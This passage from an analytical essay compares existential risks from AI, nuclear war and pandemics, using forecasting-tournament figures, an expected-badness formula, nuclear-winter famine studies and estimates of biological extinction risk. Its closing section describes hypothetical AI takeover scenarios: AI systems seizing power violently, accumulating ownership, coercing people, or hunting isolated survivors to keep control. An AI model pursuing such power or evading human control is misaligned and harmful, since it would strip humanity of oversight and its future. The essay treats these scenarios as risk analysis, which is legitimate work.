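| Natural pathogens | 20 million | 22 million | 200 million |
| Engineered pathogens | 17 million | 27 million | 1 billion |
| Other natural causes | 1.3 million | 5.6 million | 430 million |

Without a bonus, nuclear war leads AI by 19 million expected deaths. Each billion of bonus adds 3.8 million to AI's total and 0.74 million to nuclear war's, so AI catches up when the bonus reaches about 6.2 billion. Engineered pathogens overtake natural ones at about 43 billion. At about 750 billion, asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes also overtake natural pathogens.

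After that, the order doesn't change. When B is very large, the deaths hardly affect the result, and each risk's expected badness is close to B times its probability of extinction. The risks therefore rank by extinction probability: AI, nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, other natural causes and natural pathogens. The ratio of AI's expected badness to that of nuclear war also levels off. It is 2.8 when B is 100 billion and 5.1 when B is 10 trillion, and it can't rise much further because AI is only 5.1 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

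These five risks therefore stay in the same order whether the bonus B is 1 trillion or Bostrom's 10^16. Thorstad's simple model gives a bonus of about 770 billion if we accept the superforecasters' total of 1% by 2100 and expect the same level of risk to continue. The exact size of the bonus would still matter when comparing these risks with a problem that has almost no chance of ending civilization, such as malaria.

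The ranking is more sensitive to c, the share of the future that a catastrophe with survivors destroys, because nuclear war is more than twice as likely as AI to cause such a catastrophe. If c is 5% for both risks and the bonus is very large, AI's expected badness is 1.7 times that of nuclear war, instead of 5.1 times. If c is above 14%, nuclear war ranks as worse than AI however large the bonus is. The calculation assumes that D and c are the same for both risks, which may well be wrong.

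The ranking also depends on which years the forecast covers. For the period up to 2030, the superforecasters put extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.001% and from AI at 0.0001%, so even a very large bonus would have left nuclear war in first place. By 2050 the figures were 0.01% and 0.03%, with AI ahead. Someone planning for the next few years could therefore rank the risks differently from someone planning for the century, even if both used the same forecasts.

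With the AI experts' figures, D matters much less. If D is 2 billion and there is no bonus, their 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction give AI an expected badness of 420 million deaths, five times the superforecasters' result for nuclear war. But experts also gave higher figures for nuclear war. According to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear weapons at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' figure. Based on the two expert groups' figures, AI is still about 5.5 times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

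Participants considered more than the probability of catastrophe when they allocated money. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Both groups also had to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was spending anything on these risks, and there the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded at the time but thought nuclear risk should receive more in total.

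### Ord's estimates

Toby Ord published the best-known alternative figures in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 10% for AI that is not aligned with human values, 3.3% for engineered pandemics, 0.1% for nuclear war and 0.01% for natural pandemics. Ord and the superforecasters both ranked AI as the greatest risk, but they disagreed about the order of the next two. The superforecasters considered extinction from nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as extinction from engineered pathogens, while Ord considered an existential catastrophe 33 times as likely from engineered pandemics as from nuclear war.

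His figures cover the hundred years to 2120, while the tournament's stop at 2100. He also counts any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, not only extinction.

Ord and the superforecasters must disagree about how likely a terrible engineered pandemic is in the first place. The difference in period explains very little of the gap between their estimates, because a 3.3% risk spread evenly over a hundred years is about 2.6% over the 78 years between the tournament and 2100. The difference in definition can't explain the gap either. A pandemic that ruined the future would almost certainly kill more than 10% of people, and the superforecasters gave engineered pathogens only a 0.8% chance of killing that many. Even if every such catastrophe destroyed humanity's potential, the risk would be less than a third of Ord's estimate.

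Ord and the superforecasters give nearly the same figures for nuclear war, 0.1% and 0.074%, so the reversal comes almost entirely from their figures for pathogens. They agree on the ratio between nuclear and natural risks but not on how AI compares with either, although Hadshar writes that they agree on all three. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, compared with about five times for the superforecasters.

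Other estimates of biological risk don't settle the matter. Williams lists several, including a median of 2.05% for extinction by 2100 from a 2008 survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and 0.17% for a population decline of more than 95% from the forecasting site Metaculus. The tournament's biorisk experts gave 1.01% for extinction, about 80 times the superforecasters' figure for natural and engineered pathogens combined, but only seven of them completed the final survey. Using their figure instead of the superforecasters' would put pathogens above nuclear war at a large bonus, as Ord's estimates do.

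### Disagreement between the groups

The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes combined by 2100, compared with 9% and 1% for the superforecasters. The two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group substantially changed the other's views during four months of discussion, although participants had a financial incentive to share their best arguments.

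Experts and superforecasters agreed more easily when history offered some guidance. One question was about a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. Most teams thought such events had historically had about a 0.3% to 0.35% chance of occurring each year, which implies a 20–24% chance by 2100. Experts then lowered this to 8% and superforecasters to 4%, mainly because medicine has improved. A 2023 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes both answers as reasonable readings of the record. The large disagreements were about unprecedented events. Even a catastrophe that meets the tournament's threshold may be unprecedented. The post notes that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death killed enough people to meet it, but over several decades.

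People who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others too. Knowing about warheads doesn't help a physicist forecast the risk from AI, so this correlation suggests that many forecasts reflect a general outlook on how fragile the world is. Recruitment may have strengthened the effect, because the organisers found some of the experts through groups that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about these risks is common in that movement. Experts also dropped out far more often, with 51% leaving before the end compared with 19% of superforecasters.

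The participants called "experts" may have had less expertise than the word implies. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more concerned about AI than most, wrote that he met nobody in the tournament with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small part of it. He also thought the organisers had spread participants' attention too thinly over 59 questions instead of concentrating on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might become more capable than humans.

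Reciprocal scoring gives some support to the superforecasters' lower figures, because the best scorers in both groups gave lower estimates than their colleagues. Hadshar warns against relying on this. Superforecasters did better mostly because they were good at predicting the forecasts of other superforecasters, who form a small community and have spent years discussing forecasts with each other.

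These high scorers' forecasts, however, imply a lower q than those of their groups as a whole. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1.82%, only slightly below the 2.13% of all superforecasters. But they put the chance of extinction at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters, so their rough q is about 5% rather than 18%. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, it is 8%, compared with 25% for all AI experts. Even people who agree that an AI catastrophe is unlikely seem to be much less certain about how one would unfold.

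Wording can greatly affect estimates of such small probabilities. In a survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. One explanation is that percentages make people think of numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker among experts, who already had considered views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this in the tournament. Even an effect a thousand times smaller would change extinction forecasts by a factor of a thousand.

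The causes can also overlap. Williams noticed that experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar estimates for particular dangers, such as laboratory leaks and biological weapons attacks, yet disagreed about the total risk from pathogens. The experts may have been considering a danger that the specific questions left out, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen. Adding the AI and pathogen rows together would count that scenario twice.

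### Methods for estimating the probabilities

Asking people is only one way to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They rated the methods behind these claims for rigour (how well a method uses the limited evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles doubt), accessibility (how easily a small research group can apply it) and utility (how much its results help with decisions).

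| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
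| Surveys of opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured questioning and discussion | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The main analytical argument is the "doomsday argument", which treats a person's place among all humans who will ever live as random. On that assumption, there is a 95% chance that the people born so far make up at least 5% of the total, so it is unlikely that vastly more people will be born than have been already. The argument uses almost no evidence, and its versions give very different results. One gives a chance below 2.5% that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another gives a 20% chance of extinction within the next century.

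A toy model often estimates the probability of an unprecedented disaster by breaking it into steps that have happened before and multiplying their probabilities. For a pandemic that starts with influenza research, the steps might be an infection in the laboratory and a failure to contain it. Such models are less objective than they look. Two research teams applied the same model to the same risk and got answers that differed by a factor of more than 10 million. The absence of human extinction from the historical record is also weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would be alive to record it.

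Fault trees come from safety engineering. The analyst starts with the final disaster and works backwards through everything that could cause it, noting whether the causes must occur together or any one is enough. Bayesian networks are similar but can also represent causes that influence one another, as a food shortage and a breakdown of government might. When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

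Almost half of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, including every source that discussed AI. Beard and colleagues thought researchers should at least collect opinions more carefully. They recommended the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and then answer again. The tournament was partly similar, since participants exchanged reasons and revised their forecasts. In late 2025, researchers used three rounds of the Delphi method to study dangers from AI, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

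The tournament's main questions extended 78 years ahead, and superforecasters have no proven advantage at that range. Beard and colleagues point out that superforecasters' accuracy fell considerably for predictions more than 12 months ahead.

In *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute replied to the review, emphasizing that estimating an existential probability means studying both P and q. The two require different kinds of research. A historian of the Cold War might know a lot about how a nuclear war could start without knowing whether the survivors could grow food. It could therefore be better to ask different specialists about each number than to ask one person for the product.

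Baum also noticed from the ratings that easier methods tend to give worse results. He added that some decisions don't need the numbers, because a measure that reduces a risk and has no disadvantages is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. This helps less in choosing between risks, because money spent on one is not available for another. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) replied in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepting the trade-off between ease and quality but maintaining that researchers could easily improve both. For instance, researchers who rely on their own judgment could state their reasoning and how uncertain they are, which takes little extra work.

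### Checks on the forecasts since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did not beat simple rules that assumed no change or continued the existing trend. Group medians were clearly more accurate than individual forecasts.

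Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts did. Across four measures of AI performance, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The most striking case was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students, where AI systems reached the gold medal standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had considered this 2.3% likely, and experts 8.6%.

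The results don't support the conclusion that the experts are also right about extinction from AI. Participants with accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than the others. Faster progress makes very powerful AI more likely to arrive this century, but it doesn't show what happens afterwards, which is mainly what the groups disagreed about.

Nuclear war's lead in the ranking is fragile, however. With D at 2 billion and no bonus, AI would overtake nuclear war if both of the superforecasters' AI figures rose by 30%. Metaculus users raised their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and summer 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten calculated that the same proportional increase would bring the superforecasters' figure to about 5%. But when the institute contacted a few participants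 in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how likely it is that a catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity, both from any source and as a direct result of AI. Answers to such questions can replace the old values of P, but q also requires a forecast of extinction.

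Another LEAP survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), allows a rough update of the extinction forecast. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI when the same people made no such assumption. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and a 75% chance that, if it does arrive, it will do so by 2065.

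Multiplying the two gives a 60% chance by 2065. Combined with the superforecasters' conditional forecasts from 2022, this makes the probability of extinction by 2100 at least 0.6%. With the experts' forecasts, it is at least 3.6%. If the superforecasters' 0.38% became 0.6% and their other figures stayed the same, AI would overtake nuclear war at a bonus of about 1.1 billion instead of 6.2 billion. The calculation multiplies medians from different groups, and LEAP defines general AI less strictly, covering only mainly non-physical work. The forecasters also made the conditional forecasts before seeing any of the AI systems now in use.

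## How a pandemic or a nuclear war could become existential

The superforecasters' estimates imply that about 2% of nuclear catastrophes and about 1% of engineered-pathogen catastrophes would end in human extinction. To judge whether these values of q are reasonable, we need to know how an outbreak or a war could cause mass death, and what would then have to happen for humanity to die out or never recover.

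A disaster that killed hundreds of millions of people would still be far from causing extinction. It would have to kill 99.999% of the 8 billion people alive to leave 80,000, the upper end of the range in which Rodriguez thought extinction would become more likely than not.

### Natural pandemics

A natural pandemic in the sixth century is thought to have killed 25 million people, more than 10% of the world's population (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017, *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*). After Europeans brought new diseases to North America, three indigenous communities lost 86%, 95% and 98% of their people. These losses are among the most extreme on record, but if a disease killed 98% of the people alive today, 160 million would survive.

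Disease contributed to 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to *Extinction of the human species*. Most of the recorded cases were amphibians, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of only one mammal, a rat that lived on a single island. Humans are much harder to wipe out because they live almost everywhere.

To kill everyone, a disease would have to infect every person and kill all of them. Some diseases kill nearly all untreated patients, and others eventually infect more than 95% of a population, but no known disease combines all the worst traits. If one infected 95% of people and killed 99% of those, about 400 million people would escape infection and another 76 million would recover. Even if it infected 99.9% of people and killed 99.9% of those, about 16 million people would be left.

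Some survivors would live in remote places that the disease never reached, and others would have a rare genetic resistance. The two groups would have very different prospects. If one person in 10,000 were resistant, there would be 800,000 resistant people worldwide, but a city of a million would have only 100, surrounded by the dead and without working services. An island that avoided infection would still have its families, farms and skilled workers.

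As deaths rise in a pandemic, people avoid one another and governments close borders, and a deadlier disease gives them stronger reasons to do so. A community can survive by avoiding contact until the outbreak ends elsewhere or someone finds a treatment. Evolution may also make the disease less deadly, because strains that kill their hosts quickly often have less time to spread.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh writes in *Extinction of the human species* that he knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of extinction. Humanity's long survival is also some evidence that natural extinction risks are low. But our ancestors did not live in crowded cities connected by air travel, so their survival is weaker evidence about pandemics than about asteroids.

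A pandemic could also do lasting damage without infecting everyone. If too many workers died or stayed at home, supplies of food, water and power could fail, and hunger and violence could kill people who had escaped the disease. Such a collapse might not be permanent, because a pandemic leaves farmland, machines and libraries intact, which makes recovery easier than after a disaster that destroys them.

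### Engineered pandemics and intent

The defences against a natural disease are less reliable against people who want to defeat them. A natural disease spreads without aim, so it is unlikely to overcome every defence at once. Someone who wanted to kill everyone could try to anticipate the defences and could try again if people survived. Advances in biotechnology might also let people create diseases more dangerous than natural ones. The Future of Life Institute quotes another paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that attributes the vast majority of global catastrophic biological risk to human agency.

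It is much less clear who would want such an outcome. Many states have had biological weapons programmes, and for most of the twentieth century at least one was active. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 confirmed or possible uses of biological weapons by states between 1915 and 2000. The deadliest attack in the data they used to estimate severity killed about 30,000 people. A catastrophe, as the tournament defines it, would have to kill about 27,000 times as many.

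States have a reason not to release a disease that could kill their own citizens. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had directly tried to develop a weapon that threatened humanity's existence. But they worry that deterrence could give states a reason to build one. A government might hope that nobody would attack it if its response could kill everyone, and such a threat could go wrong even if the government never intended to carry it out.

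A few small groups have wanted to kill most or all of humanity, but none has had the ability. The danger could grow if the necessary technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, because someone with this rare motive would then be more likely to have the means to act on it.

Engineered pathogens could also escape by accident, or an attacker could use them for a limited purpose and lose control. Nobody would then be trying to reach the last survivors, so isolation and changes in behaviour would offer much the same protection as in a natural pandemic. The q for engineered pandemics is therefore an average over very different events. Suppose 90% of the catastrophes are accidents or limited attacks with a q of 0.1%, and the other 10% are attempts to kill everyone with a q of 10%. The overall q is then about 1.1%, and more than 90% of the extinction risk comes from the deliberate attempts.

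### Three estimates of biological extinction risk

Because no biological event has come close to causing human extinction, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used three indirect methods to estimate the risk. One was to use Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were about 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. The survey was informal, and its organisers had not tested whether the participants were good at estimating probabilities.

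Another method started from laboratory research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in such research in the United States would start a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gave a chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would be existential.

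That last number serves as q, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie admit that it is somewhat arbitrary. It applies to any global pandemic that starts this way, including many that would kill far fewer than 800 million people. If only one in ten of these pandemics met the tournament's threshold, q for those would be one in 1,000.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks and wars. Earlier research on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons had found that attacks ten times as deadly are about a third as likely. If there is one attack a year and this pattern holds even for the largest attacks, the chance of an attack that kills more than 5 billion people is about 1 in 70,000 a year. They assumed that a tenth of attacks that deadly would lead to extinction, for instance because society broke down afterwards.

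For wars, the same kind of calculation implies that one war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war begins every two years, that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of these extreme death tolls, and that a tenth of those cases would end in extinction. The table converts the results to a common period, treating the survey's estimates for 2100 as estimates for a century, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie did:

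| Method | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|
| Survey, engineered pandemics | 1 in 50 |
| Survey, natural pandemics | 1 in 2,000 |
| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 |
| Extrapolation from attacks | 1 in 7,000 |
| Extrapolation from wars | 1 in 20,000 |

The highest estimate is 12,500 times the lowest. The extrapolations also imply a value for q. On the curve for attacks, 40% of attacks that kill at least 800 million people kill more than 5 billion. If a tenth of the attacks that kill more than 5 billion lead to extinction, q is about 4%, several times the superforecasters' figure. But most attacks on record killed nobody or only a handful of people, so they provide very little evidence about an attack that could kill billions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call the extrapolation "naive".

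They warn that the true risk could differ from their estimates by many orders of magnitude. Better vaccines could greatly reduce it and wider access to dangerous technology could greatly increase it, but data on past attacks don't capture either effect. This uncertainty is worrying because even a small chance that the risk is high can account for most of the average risk.

Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that robust probabilities are not possible for this risk. He contrasts Millett and Snyder-Beattie's view that it is extremely low with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. He thinks the most plausible extinction scenarios may involve one or more diseases combined with other disasters.

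### From nuclear explosions to famine

A nuclear war would kill many people immediately through blast, heat and radiation, but the famine that might follow could kill far more. Explosions over cities and industrial areas would start large fires, and their smoke could cool the climate. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains why the height of the smoke matters.

Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds. Smoke that gets there can stay for years, spread around the world and cool the surface by blocking sunlight. Scientists call the cooling a nuclear winter if it is severe enough to bring winter temperatures in summer.

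The best-known estimates of the resulting famine come from Xia and colleagues (2022). *Extinction of the human species* reports their conclusion that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after a war between the United States and Russia. The researchers used a climate model to simulate how six different amounts of soot in the stratosphere would affect temperature, rainfall and sunlight, then fed the results into models of crops and fisheries to calculate how much food each country could produce.

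The table below gives their results for a world of 6.7 billion people. The first five rows are for wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is for a war that includes attacks on the United States, Russia, China and several of their allies or rivals.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
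| 16 | 250 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

Direct deaths stay below 10% of the population in every row, so none of these wars would reach the tournament's threshold for a catastrophe through direct deaths alone. Adding deaths from famine would push all but the smallest war over it.

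In the largest war, temperatures over farmland fall by as much as 14.8°C, and calories from the main crops fall by about 90% three to four years later. In the smallest war, crop calories fall by 7% over the first five years, which would be a larger drop than any since worldwide records began in 1961.

The death tolls also depend on what people do with the remaining food. Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that farmers divert half of their livestock's grain to humans. They also assumed that each country gives as many people as possible enough to live on and the rest nothing. Under these assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot would leave 2.5 billion people without food. With the same amount of soot, there would in principle be enough for everyone if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted nothing at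 home and shared food equally across the world.

Such cooperation is unlikely after a nuclear war, but some adaptation seems probable. Xia and colleagues left out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* considers possible balanced diets from such foods after the largest war, though it is uncertain how much industry, energy and trade would still function. Other omissions make the estimates too low, because the crop model does not include shortages of fuel and fertilizer, radioactive contamination or damage from ultraviolet light.

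These results suggest that D could be well above the 2 billion used in the earlier comparison. If D were 4 billion for nuclear war and stayed at 2 billion for AI, AI would overtake nuclear war at a bonus of about 32 billion instead of 6.2 billion.

### The dispute over soot

Xia and colleagues started with soot already in the stratosphere, but scientists disagree about how much would get there. Reisner and colleagues (2019) predict that a nuclear war would produce and spread less soot, with milder consequences. The amount reaching the stratosphere depends heavily on how the fires burn. In strong winds, a large fire may move across a city as a conflagration. In other conditions, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, whose rising column of hot air carries smoke much higher. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) notes that estimates of smoke height often rely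 on fires such as the one in Hamburg during the Second World War, or on simulations from the 1980s.

At the request of the US Congress, a National Academies committee reviewed this research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). It traced the effects of nuclear explosions through fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society. The committee found that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about the fires and how people would respond. For example, modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the 1940s, and a blast can put out some fires while starting others. Uncertainty accumulates at each step, so the famine estimates are less certain than the climate models alone would suggest.

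The committee ran no models of its own and did not predict the outcome of any particular war. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was outside its remit. The largest scenario it proposed for future research involves 2,000 warheads, less than half the number in Xia and colleagues' largest scenario, although the committee cautioned that a real war could involve considerably more or fewer.

Large wildfires provide some evidence that smoke can rise high enough. Fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 sent smoke into the stratosphere, where sunlight heated it and lifted it further, and it remained there for many months. But these fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 250 times less than in the smallest nuclear scenario. They also cannot show how much soot a burning city would produce.

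Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that researchers' conclusions tend to vary with their employer. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while those at US nuclear weapons design laboratories generally do not. Severe cooling would weaken the case for striking first, because the attacker's own population could starve. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists' judgments, but acknowledges that neither side is politically neutral. A researcher's employer may be a reason to check the work carefully, but it does not settle how much soot a city would produce. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own assessment in 2027.

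The dispute affects P in the formula at least as much as D. Suppose there is a 6% chance this century of a war that would kill 300 million people directly, and another 3 billion through famine if enough soot reached the stratosphere. Someone who thinks the chance of enough soot getting there is 50% would put P at 3%, while someone who thinks it is 10% would put P at 0.6%. Both would put D at 3.3 billion, because a war without famine would not count as a catastrophe.

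### Survival and recovery after a nuclear war

Even the worst of Xia and colleagues' scenarios is far from extinction. If we subtract the 360 million direct deaths and the 5.3 billion people without food from the original 6.7 billion, about 1 billion people remain, roughly the world's population in 1800.

Most countries would lose over three-quarters of their population in the largest war, but Australia could still grow a lot of wheat, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most places. Together they have over 30 million people, so if only 1% survived, there would still be more than 300,000, well above Rodriguez's upper figure of 80,000.

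Even if they survived the cold, both countries might receive large numbers of refugees and would have to manage without imported fuel, medicine and machinery. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* examines whether New Zealand could feed itself if all trade ended, including trade with Australia. The study leaves out food stored for export because it would soon run out.

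As the smoke cleared and sunlight and warmth returned, survivors could face a new threat to their health and crops from ultraviolet radiation. Soot heats the stratosphere and speeds up the destruction of ozone, which protects the surface from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes an earlier simulation with 150 million tonnes of soot, in which global ozone loss peaked at about 75%. Six to ten years after the simulated war, the ultraviolet index in the tropics exceeded 35. The World Health Organization classifies 11 or higher as extreme.

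Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. A country struggling to feed its people could not easily contain a pandemic or divert an asteroid. Some past mass extinctions probably had several causes that made one another worse. However, he thinks extinction would be very hard to cause, even through several disasters combined.

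Failed recovery may therefore contribute more to q than extinction does. Rodriguez's main calculation allowed for up to a 3% chance of permanent collapse, which is higher than the superforecasters' rough q of 2%. Recovery could also be harder after a nuclear war than after a pandemic, because the war would destroy cities and disrupt farming for a decade or more. Survivors might also have to worry about a second war, since the National Academies assumed that countries would keep about half of their weapons in reserve.

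### What determines D and q

The table compares the three risks. "Least certain step" refers to the step where better evidence could change the estimate most.

| | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| What mainly determines D | How deadly the disease is and how quickly people contain it | The same factors, and whether someone intended to cause mass death | How many cities burn, how much soot reaches the stratosphere and how people share food |
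| What mainly determines q | Whether the loss of essential services leads to permanent collapse | Whether anyone able to cause such a pandemic wants to kill everyone | Whether survivors in the least affected regions can keep farming and eventually rebuild |
| Least certain step | From mass death to permanent collapse | From a deadly outbreak to the loss of isolated groups | From burning cities to soot in the stratosphere for P and D, and from famine to failed recovery for q |

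How much these uncertainties matter depends on the bonus. With the superforecasters' P of 4%, a q of 2% and a bonus of 100 billion, raising D for nuclear war from 2 billion to 4 billion increases its expected badness by almost half. With a bonus of 10 trillion, the same change adds only about 1%. For engineered pandemics, raising q from 1% to 4% doubles the expected badness at the smaller bonus and nearly quadruples it at the larger one. Research on soot is therefore most useful to someone who accepts a small bonus, while someone who accepts a very large one would learn more from studying intent and recovery.

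## How an AI catastrophe divides into existential and non-existential parts

A pandemic or a nuclear war becomes existential by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors unable to rebuild. AI could also cause an existential catastrophe in which hardly anyone died, because humanity could lose most of its potential if AI systems gained permanent control of the world. Forecasts that count only deaths would miss this kind of catastrophe.

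People who work on AI often state a "p(doom)", their probability of an AI disaster, without saying which disaster they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A single p(doom) can't go into the formula because these outcomes differ in deaths and long-term effects.

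### Three kinds of outcome

| Outcome | Deaths | Humanity's future | Place in a forecast of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass deaths followed by recovery | Hundreds of millions or more | Mostly intact | Catastrophe |
| Extinction | Everyone | Lost | Catastrophe and extinction |
| Permanent loss of human control, with survivors | Anywhere from none to billions | Mostly lost | Absent, or listed as a catastrophe that is not existential |

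The third row covers very different events. A reader named Ryan described several of them in a comment on a 2023 study of AI risk by the Forecasting Research Institute. In one, AI systems take over violently and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, but leave the rest alive with perhaps a billionth of all resources. In another, AI systems gain legal rights, compete peacefully in the economy and eventually own almost everything. In a third, they keep people alive but force them to do things they never agreed to.

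Some losses of control would be temporary. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026) describes a scheme that grades them by severity and by how hard the consequences are to stop. A "bounded" loss of control is severe but people can end it, while a "strict" one is severe and persistent. Only a strict loss could receive the existential bonus. People could also lose control without any AI system resisting its operators. Competition and trust might lead them to delegate more and more decisions to AI until they could no longer understand or correct those decisions. This catastrophe might have no specific date, which makes it hard to forecast.

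With three outcomes, the formula becomes:

expected badness = M × (D + c × B) + E × (X + B) + T × (L + s × B)

M is the probability of mass deaths followed by recovery, E is the probability of extinction, and T is the probability that some people survive but humanity permanently loses control. L is the number of deaths in the loss-of-control case, and s is the share of the future's value that the loss of control destroys. The other letters mean the same as before.

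With the superforecasters' figures for AI from the 2022 tournament, E is 0.38% and M is 1.75%. If D is 2 billion, c is zero and the bonus is 100 billion, the first two terms add up to 445 million, as before. If we also include an invented 0.5% chance of a takeover that kills 10 million people and destroys the whole value of the future, the total more than doubles. The takeover adds only 50,000 expected deaths, but the lost future value adds 500 million death-equivalents. The existential share q also rises from 18% to about a third.

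Deadlier takeovers cause a different error. The tournament would count a takeover that killed 2 billion people as a catastrophe, but its forecasts would not distinguish it from a disaster followed by recovery. If such takeovers made up a fifth of the 1.75%, the expected badness would rise by 350 million while the forecast deaths stayed the same.

The value of s is open to dispute. Ryan thought people might disagree about how bad a peaceful takeover would be, since everyone alive could still live a full and comfortable life. For someone who wants humanity to continue, as Frick does, survival under AI rule might be a much smaller loss than extinction. For a utilitarian, survival could be nearly as bad as extinction if humans kept only a billionth of the resources. The utilitarian's judgment also depends on what the AI systems do with the rest and whether they have valuable lives themselves.

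### Why the existential share could be higher

Isolated communities are humanity's best protection against a pandemic or a nuclear winter. An AI system with the goal of killing everyone could look for those communities and try again after a failed attempt. A human attacker could do this too, but would have to survive the pandemic or famine.

An AI system whose only goal was to keep power could do so without finding every survivor, as long as it stopped them from building a civilization that could challenge it. Rodriguez's case for recovery relies on survivors having skills, books and scrap metal, and being free to use them.

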